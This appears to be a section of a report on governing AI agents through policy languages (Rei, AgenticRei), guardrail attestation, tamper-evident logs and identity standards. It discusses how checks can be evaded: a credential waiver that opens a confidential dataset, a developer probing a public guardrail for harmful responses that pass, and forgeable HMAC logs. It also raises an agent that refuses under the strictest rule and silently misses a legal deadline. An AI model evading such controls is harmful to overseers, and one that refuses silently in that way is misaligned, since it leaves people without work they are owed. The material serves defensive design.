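Requiring everyone's permission is not always safe, because a refusal can itself break a rule when one party requires an action that another forbids. Suppose a regulator orders the accounting firm to hand over the names of employees with unusual overtime by Friday, but the firm's contract with the company forbids passing on names. The firm's agent must break either the order or the contract. A system that always applies the strictest rule would refuse, and might not report that it had missed a legal deadline.

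Sometimes there is no strictest rule. KYA keeps records for the longest minimum period that applies, so records covered by both a five-year and a six-year rule are kept for six years. This works when every rule sets a minimum, but if a contract requires the firm to delete the same records after one year, no retention period satisfies all the rules.

Joshi and colleagues use a policy language called Rei that can express duties as well as permissions. It has four kinds of rule:

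| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may do something | Install software on a managed machine |
| Prohibition | The agent may not do something | Export a regulated dataset |
| Obligation | The agent must do something | Tell the head of security about the installation |
| Dispensation | The agent no longer has an obligation | Skip a financial report for an exempt customer |

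An author can also rank two particular rules, and the ranking is itself a rule that a higher authority can control. In their prototype, AgenticRei, a request to export a regulated dataset goes through these steps:

1. Software intercepts the request and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource.
2. It discards any credential from an issuer that the policy does not trust.
3. The policy engine finds a general ban on exports, and a permission for agents with a credential from the compliance authority.
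4. The ranking puts the permission above the ban, so an agent with the credential may export the data and any other agent may not.
5. If the permission carries an obligation, the system records it with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

The published rule checks only who issued the credential. A version for real use would also have to tie the credential to one dataset. Otherwise, a waiver for a harmless file would also give access to a confidential one.

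To comply with the regulator's order, the firm could rank a permission to disclose the names above the contract's ban and add an obligation to disclose them by Friday. It needs both because a permission alone does not require anyone to send the names. But the ranking has authority only within the firm. The company may not accept it, and if the firm and the company are in countries with conflicting laws, there may be no higher authority to settle the matter. The system should then report a conflict rather than a refusal, early enough for lawyers to deal with it before the deadline.

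Rei also helps when organisations use different words. If a shared dictionary lists genetic test results as a kind of health data, a ban on reading health data automatically covers them. The company and the firm could likewise list "overtime hours" as a kind of payroll data, although the ban would miss any term that nobody had added.

The evidence for AgenticRei is limited to worked examples and a speed test, in which each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on one machine. The prototype compared the names of credential issuers but did not verify signatures, and its connection to A2A was unfinished. The examples also show that such rules are hard to write. In a payments example, the explanation requires a report only above a legal threshold, but the printed rules require one for every payment the treasury approves. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei still lacks a way to check policies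 for conflicts before deployment.

### Central rules or local rules

The main argument for uniform rules is that an auditor can test every platform against one text. Local exceptions create gaps, and a coordinator that can choose between agents will tend to find them. Lessons can also spread faster under central rules. Quadri points out that a company adjusting its own weights may miss an attack pattern that is visible only across many customers.

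But Quadri also argues for local weights, because a tool that changes records is riskier in a hospital than in a warehouse. Laws differ too. KYA's tables give 72 hours to report a data breach under Europe's GDPR, 24 hours under its financial-sector law DORA, and 60 days under the American health-privacy law HIPAA. A company could meet the shortest deadline everywhere but would still have to send different reports to different authorities. Some rules, such as those about screen taps, are also of no use to agents that run on a server.

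Arguments for local rules often rest partly on reliability. Minsky and Ungureanu call a central coordinator a bottleneck and a dangerous single point of failure. Kaptein and colleagues propose a central policy engine but accept that it has this weakness. They say it must fail closed if regulations require a guarantee, so it needs backups.

This is an argument against central enforcement, but not against common rules. Under law-governed interaction, every controller in a group has the same law and applies it separately. However, controllers can end up with different versions of the law, and some rules can't be applied separately. For example, enforcing a rule against combining names with salaries requires information about what all the agents have read, whereas a query budget can be divided among them.

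Most companies will probably want a few shared rules and many local ones. The payroll rule should be shared, because a leak through any agent harms the whole company. Limits on how many messages the phone agent may send to suppliers can stay local.

### What an agent can prove to a partner

Before the accounting firm accepts data or instructions from the coordinator, it needs evidence of which company the agent acts for, which policy version the agent ran under, and what the policy system decided about this action. Signed calls can establish who sent a request, but the policy version and the decision are harder to prove.

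The company could send the firm a copy of its policy and a hash, and the firm could confirm that they match. That would identify the text, but it would not prove any of the following:

- that the coordinator's enforcement point had loaded this policy
- that the action passed through the enforcement point
- that the facts given to the policy were true
- that the policy was still current, or any good.

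Remote attestation can help with the first two. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run a safety check inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from other programs:

1. When the checking program starts, the hardware computes a hash m of its code.
2. The program passes an input x to the agent and checks the agent's response r.
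3. It computes d = Hash(x, r), and the hardware's attestation service signs a statement containing m and d.
4. The partner verifies the signature, compares m with the hash of the published code, and compares d with the messages it has seen.

The company can keep the agent's prompt and design secret. Jin and colleagues altered the checking code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Responses and checks were 25 to 38 per cent slower in the protected area, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one.

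The proof shows that a check ran, but not that its result was correct. One of the checks in these experiments, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe content. The code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can look for harmful responses that pass the check. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the method as proof of safety. The partner must also trust the cloud provider that operates the hardware.

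Other designs attest to more. *KNOX* (2026) signs a policy together with the inputs that produced it, including the user's prompt and the applicable regulations, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), written for shared supercomputers, attests to whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what the accounting firm wants to know, but it still depends on the system observing every relevant action.

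A decision record has to be credible to someone who doesn't trust the company that wrote it. AgenticRei's log stores the rule that applied and a hash of the policy, but somebody with access could alter the log unnoticed. KYA links its entries with HMAC codes, so changing one entry breaks the chain. But, as with macaroons, anyone who can verify the codes can also forge them. If the company gave the firm the key, either could rewrite the record and blame the other. Quadri plans to add signatures that need several parties. Until then, some users publish a short code for the whole chain in a separate public log, which makes later changes detectable without revealing the contents.

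### Standards for agent identity

Official work on these questions is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at the US standards agency NIST to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a demonstration project is planned. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* reports that the paper covers delegation and audit as well as authentication, and that the final product would be a practice guide based on commercially available technology.

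In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which are useful to any company whose agents carry them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for managing agents' identities in October. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, among the industry groups working on the related gap between identity and authority.

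A common identity format would help the accounting firm confirm that the coordinator belongs to the company and has authority to request an audit. The two companies would still have to decide whether the contract overrides the company's ban on sending names, preferably before their agents exchange any files.
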